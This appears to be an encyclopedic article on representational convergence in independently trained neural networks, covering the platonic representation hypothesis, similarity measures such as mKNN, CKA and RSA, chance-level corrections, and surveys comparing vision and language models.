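# Representational convergence across independently trained neural networks

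## What it means for two networks to represent the world alike

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to arrange the same inputs in increasingly similar ways as the networks become larger or more capable. Researchers have reported it between networks with different designs and training tasks, and even between networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers the best-known interpretation and argues that these networks are all approaching one statistical model of the real world. Others think the networks resemble each other mostly because people build and train them in similar ways. The correct explanation would help predict whether different AI systems will tend to make the same mistakes.

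### Networks, layers and representations

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of simple steps. For a photograph, the input numbers are the colour values of its pixels, and for text they are codes for words or pieces of words. The steps are grouped into layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed, simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer.

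Training sets a network's weights, which begin as random numbers. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over millions or billions of examples. A language model is usually trained to predict the next word of a text, while a vision model may be trained to name the object in a photograph. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and a number called the random seed determines both. Two runs that differ only in their seed therefore end with different weights.

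A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector, or list of numbers, formed by the outputs of all the neurons in that layer. This vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron, and two inputs have similar representations when their arrows point in similar directions. Suppose a vision model receives photographs of a dog, a wolf and a car, and a language model receives the three words. In the vision model, the arrow for "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "car" because the two animals share fur, snouts and legs. The same is true in the language model because the words "dog" and "wolf" appear in similar sentences. This relation is the same in both models even though they have never had an input in common. A finer one might differ, such as whether a dog is more like a wolf or a cat, an example that appears in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models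 Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026).

### Comparing relations instead of neurons

Comparing the two vectors entry by entry does not work because the entries do not correspond. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) explain in *Convergent Learning* that anyone can shuffle the neurons of a layer, shuffle their outgoing weights to match, and obtain an equivalent network. Which neuron becomes active for fur therefore depends on the random seed. As a result, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) note in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, plugging the early layers of one network straight into the later layers of another fails even when the two networks are identical except for the order of their neurons.

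Independently trained networks can differ in more than the order of their neurons. Li and colleagues trained four networks of one design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from four different random starting points. The networks' accuracies were nearly equal, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each neuron in one network, the researchers then found the neuron in another whose activity correlated with it most closely. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, so some features appeared in both networks while others had no single counterpart. Some groups of neurons jointly covered the same range of patterns without matching one for one. The researchers suggest that one network might use six neurons for human faces where another uses five.

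The axes of a representation are largely arbitrary. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes an example from chemistry, in which seven separately trained models of materials each have their own internal coordinate system. Researchers could still map all seven into one common space.

What separate training runs can have in common is the set of relations among inputs. Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function f that assigns a vector to each input, and they describe it by its kernel:

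K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Shuffling the neurons changes only the order of the addition, so the inner product stays the same, as it does when the whole space is rotated. For n inputs, the kernel is an n-by-n table of numbers however many neurons the layer has, so researchers can compare a narrow network with a wide one. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described the method to Quanta Magazine as measuring "the similarity of similarities". To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers take a set of captioned pictures, compute one table from the pictures and one from the captions, and check how far the tables agree. Researchers can score that agreement in many ways, and the choice affects the answer considerably.

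### The platonic hypothesis and the Anna Karenina scenario

The platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained on different tasks, datasets and kinds of data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". Huh and colleagues picture a world of events, Z. A camera turns those events into images, X, and a person describing them turns them into text, Y. A network trained on X or Y learns which things tend to occur together. They argue that if it does this well enough, it ends up with the statistics of Z, and its representation no longer depends on whether the data were images or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, and the training data correspond to the shadows, which are all the prisoners can see of the objects outside.

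The 2024 position paper acknowledges that its mathematical argument strictly holds only when each kind of data preserves all the information in the underlying event. Often some of that information is lost. For example, the word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green, and "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a picture.

This idea is easy to confuse with an older and weaker one, the "Anna Karenina" scenario, which Bansal and colleagues described in 2021. In that scenario, all successful networks end up with roughly the same internals. The name comes from Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. The opposite extreme is the "snowflakes" scenario, in which every training run produces its own internals, incompatible with those of any other run. If the Anna Karenina scenario is right, it should be possible to join the early layers of one good network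 to the later layers of another with little loss in performance, and layers from a better network should improve a worse one.

In the Anna Karenina scenario, the shared representation can be wrong. Suppose that every available photograph of a wolf had snow in the background. All the networks that did well on those photographs might build snow into their representation of wolves. They would then be alike and pass every available test, but their shared representation of wolves would be wrong. Huh and colleagues add the condition that the shared representation must reflect the world behind the data, so evidence that good networks are alike only partly supports the platonic hypothesis. Quanta Magazine sensibly ranks this evidence by how much the models' training data differ. Similarity between models trained on the same data may come from the quirks of that data, so similarity across different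 datasets is stronger evidence, and similarity across different kinds of data is the strongest. This is why so much of the argument concerns image models and text models.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of convergence, in which models may come to share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. That structure need not amount to a single underlying reality. The paper also warns that a similarity score alone cannot distinguish a real feature of the world from a spurious correlation in the data.

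### From 2015 to the disputes of 2026

Neuroscientists compared patterns of similarity in brains before anyone did so for trained networks. Machine learning researchers took up the question in 2015, when Li and colleagues compared four ImageNet networks and Lenc and Vedaldi ran the first experiments that joined the layers of one vision network to another's. For some years, most of the work was on vision networks. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) broadened it by reporting that stronger language models are more similar to vision models. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that half the community finds the claim obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong.

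Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. After correcting for this, they found that networks still agree on which inputs are neighbours, but the evidence that they converge on the same overall arrangement of inputs largely disappeared. They named the narrower claim, that networks converge on neighbours, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) then argued in *Back into Plato's Cave* that image and text models share only coarse categories. For example, when there are enough pictures to choose from, the vision model's nearest neighbour for a car is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car.

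Replies came within months. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found agreement in relational structure well beyond immediate neighbours, though the agreement weakened when distances also had to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributed much of the disagreement to different criteria of similarity and left open whether representations converge in their larger-scale structure. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argued that the mismatch between vision and language is a property of the data and that no amount of scaling will remove it. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) again found the link between alignment and capability in newer language models when the captions were clean and informative, but image and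 text models were still far less similar to each other than two models of the same kind.

### Blind spots and misgeneralization

People increasingly use one model to check another, or have several models vote on an answer. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. So the central question about representational convergence is whether it means that separately trained networks share their faults, or mainly that they have learned the same real structure in the world.

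A blind spot is a class of inputs or questions that a model systematically gets wrong without its training or tests revealing the problem. For example, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) note in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that most conventionally trained vision models rely on texture, whereas people rely more on overall shape. This does little harm on ordinary photographs, because something shaped like a cat nearly always has a cat's fur. A test made of such photographs would not show how the model handles a porcelain cat, which has the shape but not the fur.

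Misgeneralization is behaviour that fits the training data but extends to new situations in an unintended way. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When it was somewhere else, the agent ran competently to the end and missed the coin.

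Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Goal Misgeneralization* how two settings of a network's weights can both score well on the training data and still behave differently on new data. Training finds one or the other depending on the network's inductive biases (its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others) and on chance effects such as the starting weights. Separately trained networks will tend to make mistakes on the same inputs if the outcome depends mostly on biases they share, but if it depends mostly on chance, they should reach different solutions, and one will often be right where another is wrong.

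### What the two explanations predict

On the shared-structure explanation, models become similar because the world they model has one structure. On the shared-training explanation, they become similar because their data, objectives, architectures or starting weights are similar. (An architecture is the design of a network: the kinds of layers and how they connect.)

The explanations make different predictions about networks trained on different data. If networks converge mainly because their data share an underlying structure, those trained on separate datasets should still become more alike as they improve, because every dataset records the same world. If they converge mainly because they are trained in similar ways, changing one network's data or design should make it less similar to the other, however capable both are.

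On inputs unlike anything in training, shared structure should keep networks in agreement to the extent that they have learned regularities that still hold. Beyond that, their errors should differ. Shared training would instead lead networks trained in similar ways to extrapolate alike, whether correctly or not, while networks trained differently would diverge.

Bosch and colleagues think that a system's representations depend on its *Umwelt*, a biologist's term for the slice of the world that an animal can sense and act on. In their view, a network's data, objective and architecture play this part. Differences between networks should then be systematic, and it is natural to expect errors to cluster in the same way. If all networks were instead converging on one best representation, whatever they did not share would be idiosyncratic noise. Comparing errors is an imperfect test of these views,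 since even ideal learners would share errors wherever their data leave something out.

Some recent findings point towards shared training as the source of similarity. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found language models more alike on problems that most of them failed than on those most of them solved, except in mathematics. They also found that untrained networks scored as more alike than trained ones, a result that knowledge of the world cannot explain. But Gröger and colleagues showed that the score they used is inflated by size, so the finding may reflect the measure more than the models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that architecture predicted similarity better than the developer or the data source did. It compared only a handful of models, a second score did not show the same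 split, and the paper leaves the question open.

Similarities between networks can come from both the world and their training data. Bosch and colleagues accept that some features may be common to all animals, since echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers can each reveal a solid obstacle. Dogs resemble wolves, and the web also happens to portray them in the same few ways, so a network could place them together for either reason or both.

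### How independent "independently trained" models are

"Independently trained" usually means only that each network had its own training run. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the networks differed only in their random starting points. Commercial models differ in more ways, but many are trained on the public web, so their training data includes many of the same pages. Huh and colleagues count training on internet-scale data among the reasons to expect convergence, so it is hard to say how much of the convergence comes from the world and how much from the shared pages.

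Like their training data, the designs of separately trained networks are not independent. Huh and colleagues concede that models may become more alike because researchers share preferences and because the "hardware lottery" favours designs that run well on existing chips. Some models are also derived from others. In their comparison of 16 language models, Usama and Chang place Nemotron-8B in the LLaMA family despite its separate name.

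Vision models and language models are not always independent of each other either. CLIP, a widely used image model, learned from pictures together with their captions, and developers build many vision models by further training a language model. Huh and colleagues also cite work in which a language model wrote code that drew pictures, and researchers then trained a decent vision model on those pictures alone. Herbst and colleagues used a Qwen language model to shorten some of their test captions, and Qwen models were among those they tested. In practice, a vision model that has never processed a caption and a language model that has never processed an image are about as independent as a pair gets. Even so, their photographs and sentences come largely from the same web, where the same people chose what to photograph and what to write about.

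## How similarity between two networks is measured

Researchers use several scores to measure how closely two networks' tables of relations agree. Each score counts only some of the differences between the tables, and a raw score means little unless it is compared with the score expected by chance.

### From inputs to tables

The comparison starts with a set of inputs. Two vision models can receive the same photographs. When one network is a language model, each picture and its caption count as one item. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 such pairs from Wikipedia.

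The researchers then run both networks and read one vector per item from a chosen layer. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models. Each layer of their vision models has one vector that summarises the whole image, but a language model has a separate vector for every word or piece of a word, so they averaged these over the caption. When they used only the vector for the last piece, they found no strong similarity. They also scaled all vectors to length 1 and capped the largest entries, because a few neurons in networks of this type take extreme values.

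The cap can reverse the result. *From Plato to Aristotle* compared BLOOMZ language models of increasing size with vision models, using layers halfway through each network. With the cap, similarity to the vision models rose with language model size, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for one common similarity score and 0.70 for another. With length scaling alone, similarity fell with size, and the correlations were −0.92 and −1.00.

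The researchers build each network's table from the vectors, filling the cells with either inner products or distances. Neuroscientists call a table of distances a representational dissimilarity matrix. According to *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, the basic form is square and symmetric, with zeros on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself. With such tables, neuroscientists don't have to match a brain region's neurons to a model's units, which often takes a separate experiment, as *Representational geometry* points out. The last step is to compare the two tables, and the scores differ in how they do this.

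### Counting shared neighbours

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) depends only on which items are close together. For each item i, take the k items nearest to it in network A, written N_A(i), and the k nearest in network B, written N_B(i). The score is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, averaged over all n items:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The bars count the items that appear in both sets. The n items among which one looks for neighbours form the gallery.

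Here is an invented example with six items and k = 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, each network has a single neuron, so an item's representation is a position on a line.

| Item | Position, vision model | Position, language model | Two nearest, vision model | Two nearest, language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | 2 |
| dog | 2 | 1 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
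| wolf | 3 | 5 | dog, cat | horse, dog | 1 |
| horse | 7 | 8 | wolf, dog | wolf, car | 1 |
| truck | 15 | 14 | car, horse | car, horse | 2 |
| car | 16 | 12 | truck, horse | truck, horse | 2 |

The networks share 10 of the 12 neighbours, so mKNN is about 0.83. The score doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours within a set or on anything beyond the k-th neighbour. For example, if the truck and the car both moved 100 units further away in the vision model, to 115 and 116, every item would keep the same two neighbours and the score would not change.

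### Comparing the whole tables

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every cell of the tables. First subtract from each neuron's output its average over all items. Then fill a table K with the inner products for network A and a table L with those for network B:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The numerator multiplies matching cells and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out the overall size of the tables. The score runs from 0 to 1. CKA ignores rotations and reordered neurons, because they leave the inner products unchanged. It also ignores rescaling of all the vectors, which multiplies the whole table by a constant that cancels. But stretching the space in one direction changes the score, and so does moving distant items. In the example, CKA drops from 0.92 to 0.77 when the truck and the car move 100 units away.

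Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses tables of distances, D_A and D_B. It ranks all pairs of items from closest to furthest in each network and correlates the two sets of ranks:

RSA = corr(rank D_A(i, j), rank D_B(i, j)), over all pairs i < j

RSA depends only on how the pairs rank by distance. In the example, it stays at 0.86 when the truck and the car move away, because the order of the 15 pairs does not change. Unlike mKNN, RSA changes when distant items swap places. With straight-line distance, rotation and rescaling do not change RSA. Some researchers instead define distance as one minus the correlation between two items' vectors, which rotation can change.

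Procrustes distance treats each representation as a cloud of points. It measures the gap that remains after one cloud is rotated and reflected to lie as close as possible to the other. Rotating or reflecting a representation therefore does not affect the result, but changing any of the distances between its points can. In the version that Gröger and colleagues use, the overall scale also affects the result.

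Researchers agree that a measure should ignore trivial differences such as reordered axes, but not on what else it should ignore. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) does not claim that its neighbour-based measure is the correct one. Huh and colleagues chose mKNN after CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Their argument is reasonable, but a trend that appears under a measure chosen this way is weaker evidence than one that appears under most measures. When they compared 78 vision models with one another, most of the measures they tried were highly correlated, but the results depended more on the choice of measure when they compared vision models with language models.

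### What chance alone produces

If the two networks' representations are unrelated, network B's k neighbours for any item are a random draw from the other n − 1 items, and each of network A's neighbours has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among them. The expected mKNN is therefore k/(n − 1). In the six-item example this is 2/5, or 0.4, so the score of 0.83 is only about twice the score expected by chance. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, the expected score is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098.

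The number of neurons does not appear in this formula, so wide and narrow networks have the same chance level. The choice of k matters more, because Koepke and colleagues note that mKNN approaches 1 for any two networks as k approaches the size of the gallery, when both sets of neighbours contain nearly every item. To correct for chance, they subtract the chance level from the score and divide the result by one minus the chance level. With 1,024 items and k = 10, this changes scores by at most about 0.009.

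The chance level of linear CKA depends heavily on width. Gröger and colleagues state that it is of order d/n, where d is the number of neurons, and a short derivation from one of their results gives a fuller formula. Suppose that both networks have d neurons and that every output is an independent random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. CKA can also be written in terms of covariances between neurons, which measure how far two neurons' outputs rise and fall together:

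- The numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between A's neurons and B's. There are d² of these. The true values are all zero, but in a sample of n items each has an expected square of 1/(n − 1). The total is d²/(n − 1), which is the result that Gröger and colleagues prove.
- The denominator is, on average, close to the same sum within one network. The d(d − 1) covariances between different neurons again contribute 1/(n − 1) each. The d neurons' own variances contribute 1 + 2/(n − 1) each. The total is d + d(d + 1)/(n − 1).

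Dividing the first total by the second gives

chance level of linear CKA ≈ d/(n + d)

The formula is an approximation because it divides one average by another instead of averaging the ratio, but the difference is small when n and d are large. Two networks of pure noise score about 0.5 when they have as many neurons as items, and about 0.89 when they have eight times as many. When d is much smaller than n, the formula is almost exactly d/n, which agrees with Gröger and colleagues. It has to level off for wide networks because CKA cannot exceed 1.

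Random vectors in a space with very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If two networks represent items as such vectors, each network's table has large values on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and values near zero elsewhere. The two tables look alike although they contain no information about how the items are related. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) gives as its most extreme example of this bias two independent Gaussian clouds, which correspond to a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

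Real networks are not Gaussian noise, and their items usually vary along far fewer directions than they have neurons. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives an exact formula for the average CKA after random re-pairing of the items:

average CKA = √(PR_A × PR_B) / (n − 1)

PR is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension. It equals r if the items spread equally over r directions. Two networks with an effective dimension of 100 would have a chance level of about 0.10 on 1,024 items, even if each had thousands of neurons. For Gaussian features, the formula again reduces to about d/(n + d).

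Width also inflates the scores of networks that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues construct a case in which the true CKA is below 1, such as 0.25, and prove that the measured value approaches 1 as the networks become wider and the number of items stays fixed. The problem is just as serious for brain recordings, which usually have few items and many channels. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe shuffled real recordings to destroy any link to what the person was looking at, and the CKA score barely changed.

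They recommend a debiased version of CKA, which leaves out the diagonal and averages zero for unrelated representations. But in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), Chun, Canatar and colleagues showed that a popular debiased estimator can instead be far too low, even for perfectly matched representations, when researchers record only a sample of the neurons. This matters more for brains than for artificial networks, where researchers can read every neuron.

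The chance level rises with network width for Procrustes, much as it does for CKA, but stays near zero at any width for RSA.

### Why searching over layers raises the score

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of a vision model to compare with which layer of a language model. Huh and colleagues therefore scored the possible pairs of layers and kept the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 possible pairs. Even if every pair is at chance level, the scores vary a little, and the highest of 768 will be well above their average. This highest score tends to rise as more pairs are compared.

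Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to search, so their highest similarity score tends to be higher. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the highest score and the average is at most proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of pairs. Going from 2 layers per network to 128 raises M from 4 to 16,384 and this limit by a factor of about 2.6. When they simulated networks made of pure noise, the highest CKA was larger at 128 layers than at 2. In real networks, adjacent layers resemble each other, so the search is less extensive than the number of pairs suggests, but the effect remains. Since deeper models also tend to be wider, depth and width both raise the scores of large models, which can look like convergence.

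### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by measuring how well the same two networks score when their items are deliberately mismatched. They call this null calibration, and it works as follows:

1. Compute the score with the correct pairing. If the published figure will be the highest score over all layer pairs, compute that.
2. Shuffle the items of one network at random, so that the picture of a horse might now go with the caption of a bridge. Use the same shuffle for all its layers.
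3. Recompute the same figure, including the search for the highest layer pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Sort all the scores, including the original one, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Rescale the original score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below τ.

Calibration rescales the similarity score so that a perfect score remains 1 and a threshold, set from the scores of mismatched items, becomes 0. A raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1, but only 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5. If the two networks are unrelated, the calibrated score will be above zero at most 5% of the time.

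Repeating the whole search in step 3 is essential. When Gröger and colleagues instead calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the highest result, networks of pure noise still scored higher the deeper they were. The method works for any score with a known maximum, and for CKA it closely matches the debiased version. It is also fast, because shuffling only relabels the rows and columns of a finished table. With 200 shuffles, CKA takes about 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card.

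The guarantee assumes that the items are interchangeable. If the gallery contains ten photographs of the same bridge, the shuffling has to preserve that grouping. Scoring higher than mismatched items is also a low standard. All 204 pairs of vision and language models that Gröger and colleagues tested did so by a significant margin, which shows that the two models in each pair have something in common but doesn't measure how much.

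*From Plato to Aristotle* raises a more serious problem with calibrating the highest CKA score across layer pairs. Each layer pair has its own chance level, and the threshold for the highest score tends to follow the largest of these levels, even if the highest score came from other layers. Suppose a pair of small models has a highest CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a pair of large models has a highest CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30. Calibration changes the scores to 0.22 and 0.14, so the large models appear less similar than the small ones. But if the large pair's 0.40 came from layers with a threshold of only 0.10, calibrating those layers alone would give 0.33. mKNN avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every layer pair. The problem could affect the published trends, in which calibration removed much of CKA's growth with model size but left mKNN's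 almost intact. It does not show that the raw CKA trend was right, since that trend includes the inflation that calibration was meant to remove.

### Stronger and weaker kinds of agreement

*From Plato to Aristotle* also puts the different criteria in order of strength. One criterion is stronger than another if any two networks that meet it must also meet the other. From strongest to weakest, two networks can agree on:

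- all distances between items;
- all distances apart from a common scale factor, which is the information that linear CKA uses;
- the order of all distances, from the closest pair to the furthest, which is what RSA compares;
- the order of the other items by distance from each item;
- the k nearest neighbours of each item, which mKNN compares.

Two networks that agree on all distances must also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on the neighbours. The reverse does not hold at either step. When the truck and the car moved away in the example, the distances changed but their order did not, so CKA fell while RSA and mKNN stayed the same.

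Similarity criteria cannot all be ranked by strictness. For example, the order of all distances between items determines their minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that joins them all. But knowing every item's neighbours is not enough to reconstruct the tree, or vice versa, so two networks can agree on either one and disagree on the other.

These guarantees require exact agreement, which real networks never show. Suppose there are 1,000 items, half animals and half vehicles, and two networks that keep the groups very far apart but arrange the items within each group at random. CKA would be close to 1, because the gap between the groups dominates both tables. With k = 10, each item's neighbours would be a random draw from the 499 others in its group, so mKNN would be only about 0.02. A high CKA therefore does not imply a high mKNN, even though perfect agreement on distances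 would imply perfect agreement on neighbours.

In its idealised form, the platonic hypothesis implies that networks agree on all distances, which is at the top of the list. The main evidence that Huh and colleagues give for it is mKNN, which is at the bottom. The hypothesis predicts a rise in mKNN, but mKNN would also rise if networks came to share only neighbours, so a rise is not enough to show that they agree on all distances.

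### What a similarity score leaves open

Even a calibrated similarity score has no natural scale. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) argues that no external standard determines what a good score would be, and that the choice of what to compare also matters. For example, to test whether a speech model has learned how vowels are related, researchers must first decide which stretches of audio count as a vowel. The data rule out some choices but leave more than one open, so researchers can mistake a result that depends on their choice for a fact about the model.

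Similarity scores do not measure whether the shared relations are correct. Two networks that both include snow in their representation of wolves could score highly because of that shared error. Calibrating the score by shuffling the items cannot detect the error, because shuffling breaks up false groupings as well as true ones.

A score also doesn't show whether a network uses the relations that the score measures. Suppose the largest differences between images in some layer reflect their brightness, and the next layer gives brightness a weight of zero. Two such networks could have a high CKA because of something that has no effect on their answers. CKA can also change without any change in the answers. For example, doubling the output of a neuron in the last layer before the answer and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's answers exactly the same, but it changes the distances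 between images in that layer and so generally changes the network's CKA with other networks.

Measured similarity also depends on the kind of function used to reconstruct one representation from the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) tests how well each representation can be reconstructed from the other and uses the worse of the two results as the score. Two representations can look different when only linear maps are allowed but equivalent when a more flexible network does the reconstruction. To find out whether one network can use another's representation, researchers have to feed that representation into the network and check its output, as in model stitching.

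## What surveys of trained models have found

The easiest way to look for convergence is to run already trained models on the same inputs and compare their internal representations. Huh and colleagues did this in 2024, and later surveys extend their design to other models and other kinds of data. Nearly all of these surveys find that trained networks resemble each other well beyond chance. Their results are less consistent on whether better or larger networks resemble each other more, which convergence requires.

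### The 2024 comparisons

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. They ran each model on 1,000 photographs of scenes from the Places-365 dataset and computed mKNN with k = 10. They measured the models' capability with the 19 classification tasks of the VTAB benchmark. For each task they trained only a linear classifier on the model's representation, so the result depended mainly on what the model had already learned. They grouped the models by performance and averaged the similarity within each group. The models that did well formed a tight cluster, while those that did badly resembled each other much less.

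The choice of models may explain part of this result. Only 17 of the 78 were vision transformers, the design behind most of the well-known vision models in the set, and one was an untrained network. The other 60 were smaller networks of an older design, many of them trained on computer-generated images instead of photographs. Such networks will probably do badly on photographs and also represent them unusually. The trend could therefore come partly from the difference between networks trained on photographs and the rest, rather than from good models becoming more alike as they improve.

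The comparison of vision with language used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA. Huh and colleagues measured how well each model predicted 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The better a language model predicted the text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models were also more similar to the language models. CLIP, which was trained with captions, was the most similar to the language models, but it became less similar after further training to classify photographs.

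Even so, the scores reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. With k = 10, a vision model and a language model shared on average 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours; unrelated models would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference, and others who later reanalysed the results dispute how much convergence the rising scores show.

Huh and colleagues also found that language models more similar to a leading vision model, DINOv2, did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. This adds little, because language models that predict text well tend to do well on other tests too. Their caption experiment is more informative. They took pictures with very detailed descriptions and had a language model shorten the descriptions to various lengths. Longer captions gave higher similarity between the language and vision models' representations,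 as expected if short captions leave out much of what is in the picture. They suggest that the information two kinds of data share limits how similar their representations can become.

Huh and colleagues note several other limits. They had not seen the same convergence in robotics, which has no standard way of representing the state of the world. They also expect convergence only among systems that must do many tasks well. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and each may work best with shortcuts that do not reflect reality.

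### What 162 vision models have in common

A similarity score for two models does not show which properties they share. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke the representations of 162 vision models into parts and checked which parts recurred. They used 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and read each model's second-to-last layer. For each model they computed a table S of the similarities between all the pictures and approximated it with 50 dimensions:

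S ≈ W Wᵀ

Each column of W is one dimension and gives every picture a weight of zero or more. For example, one dimension might have high weights for animals and another for red things. Two pictures are similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. Each of the 162 models had 50 dimensions, for a total of 8,100.

The researchers measured how universal each dimension was by matching its model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model. For each matched pair, they took the squared cosine between the two dimensions' weights and corrected it for chance by shuffling the pictures. They then averaged the results over the other 161 models. A dimension that recurred exactly in every model would score 1.

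Scores for individual dimensions ranged from nearly 0 to 0.54. Separate runs of the method on the same model typically agreed only to about 0.84, so the highest-scoring dimensions reached 64% of the realistic maximum. 80% of models had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter. Untrained networks scored near zero.

Human raters then looked at the pictures with the highest weights on 1,059 of the dimensions. They could find no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, the pictures had an object or a concept in common. The models therefore mostly share a division into kinds of things. But removing a model-specific dimension did about as much damage to the reconstructed similarity table as removing a universal one.

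Mahner and colleagues also averaged the scores within each model and compared models that differed mainly in one respect:

| Factor | Models compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 models of four designs, all trained to classify the same photographs | No significant difference |
| Objective | 23 networks of one design, trained on different visual tasks with the same pictures | Large difference; recognising objects and scenes gave the highest scores |
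| Objective | 10 networks of one design, trained without labels | Some methods scored higher, but not significantly |
| Objective | 9 networks trained with captions, without them, or both | Training on captions alone scored lower, but not significantly |
| Data | 12 models trained on a smaller or a larger version of ImageNet | No significant difference |
| Data | 7 CLIP models trained on different web collections | Scores closer together than for seven randomly chosen models |
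| Size | All 162 models | Correlation of 0.08 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 models | Correlation of −0.04 |

They conclude that no single factor accounts for universality and suggest that it may reflect the visual world itself. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the comparisons support, because several groups were so small that only a very large effect would have been significant. For instance, in the comparison of nine networks with and without captions, the estimated effect of the objective was large (an ω² of 0.38, or roughly 38% of the variation), but the result could still have been due to chance.

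Data and objective did matter when training was narrow. Networks trained on single visual tasks had group averages of 0.05 to 0.12, against a median of 0.22 for the full set. In a separate comparison of four networks that differed only in their data, the one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored just over 0.10. The negative results therefore seem to apply mainly to models whose training was already broad. The seven CLIP models all learned from large collections of web images, and this shared training would also produce close scores.

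The lack of a link with accuracy is harder to reconcile with the 2024 survey, where capable models were more alike, possibly because the earlier set included many networks trained on synthetic images. Once a network has learned from a broad range of photographs, further gains in accuracy may not make it more typical. The two surveys also measured different things, since Huh and colleagues compared models with others of similar ability, while Mahner and colleagues compared each model with the whole set. Mahner and colleagues point out that their set consists mostly of systems built for tasks people find useful. The photographs they used show everyday objects.

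### Pictures on which models agree

All these figures are averages over many pictures, which differ a great deal. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement for one picture at a time. The study used the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures from the 2024 paper and four large vision models: DINOv2, CLIP, a version of CLIP with further training on classification, and a model that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images. It extended the Procrustes method from two networks to several by rotating all four representations towards a common average. A picture's dispersion is the average distance between its four points, one from each model, and the common average.

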